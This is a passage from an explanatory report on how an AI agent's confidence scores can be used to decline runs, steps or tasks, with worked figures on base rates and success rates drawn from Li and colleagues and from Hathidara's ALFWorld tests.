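of them. With a base rate of 38% and a target of 95%, that is 60% of all runs. Real forecasts require more. In the illustration based on Li and colleagues' figures, declining 30 of 100 finished runs raises the success rate of the others from 38 to 52%, and declining about 54 raises it to 68%. If even the most confident runs fail too often, no cut-off will reach the target.

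How useful confidence is for accepting individual steps also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all steps that belong to successful runs. Hathidara took the 10% of recorded steps about which a trained agent was most confident. These steps belonged to successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step did, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. If the base rate is 20%, a 4.3-fold increase means that 86% of the selected steps belong to successful runs, but if it is 5%, only about 22% do.

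An agent can also decline whole tasks early on. In Hathidara's live ALFWorld tests, keeping only the half of tasks in which the agent was most confident raised the success rate from about 20% to 36%. Perfect selection would have reached about 40%, so declining the other half lost few successes, but nearly two thirds of the accepted tasks still failed.
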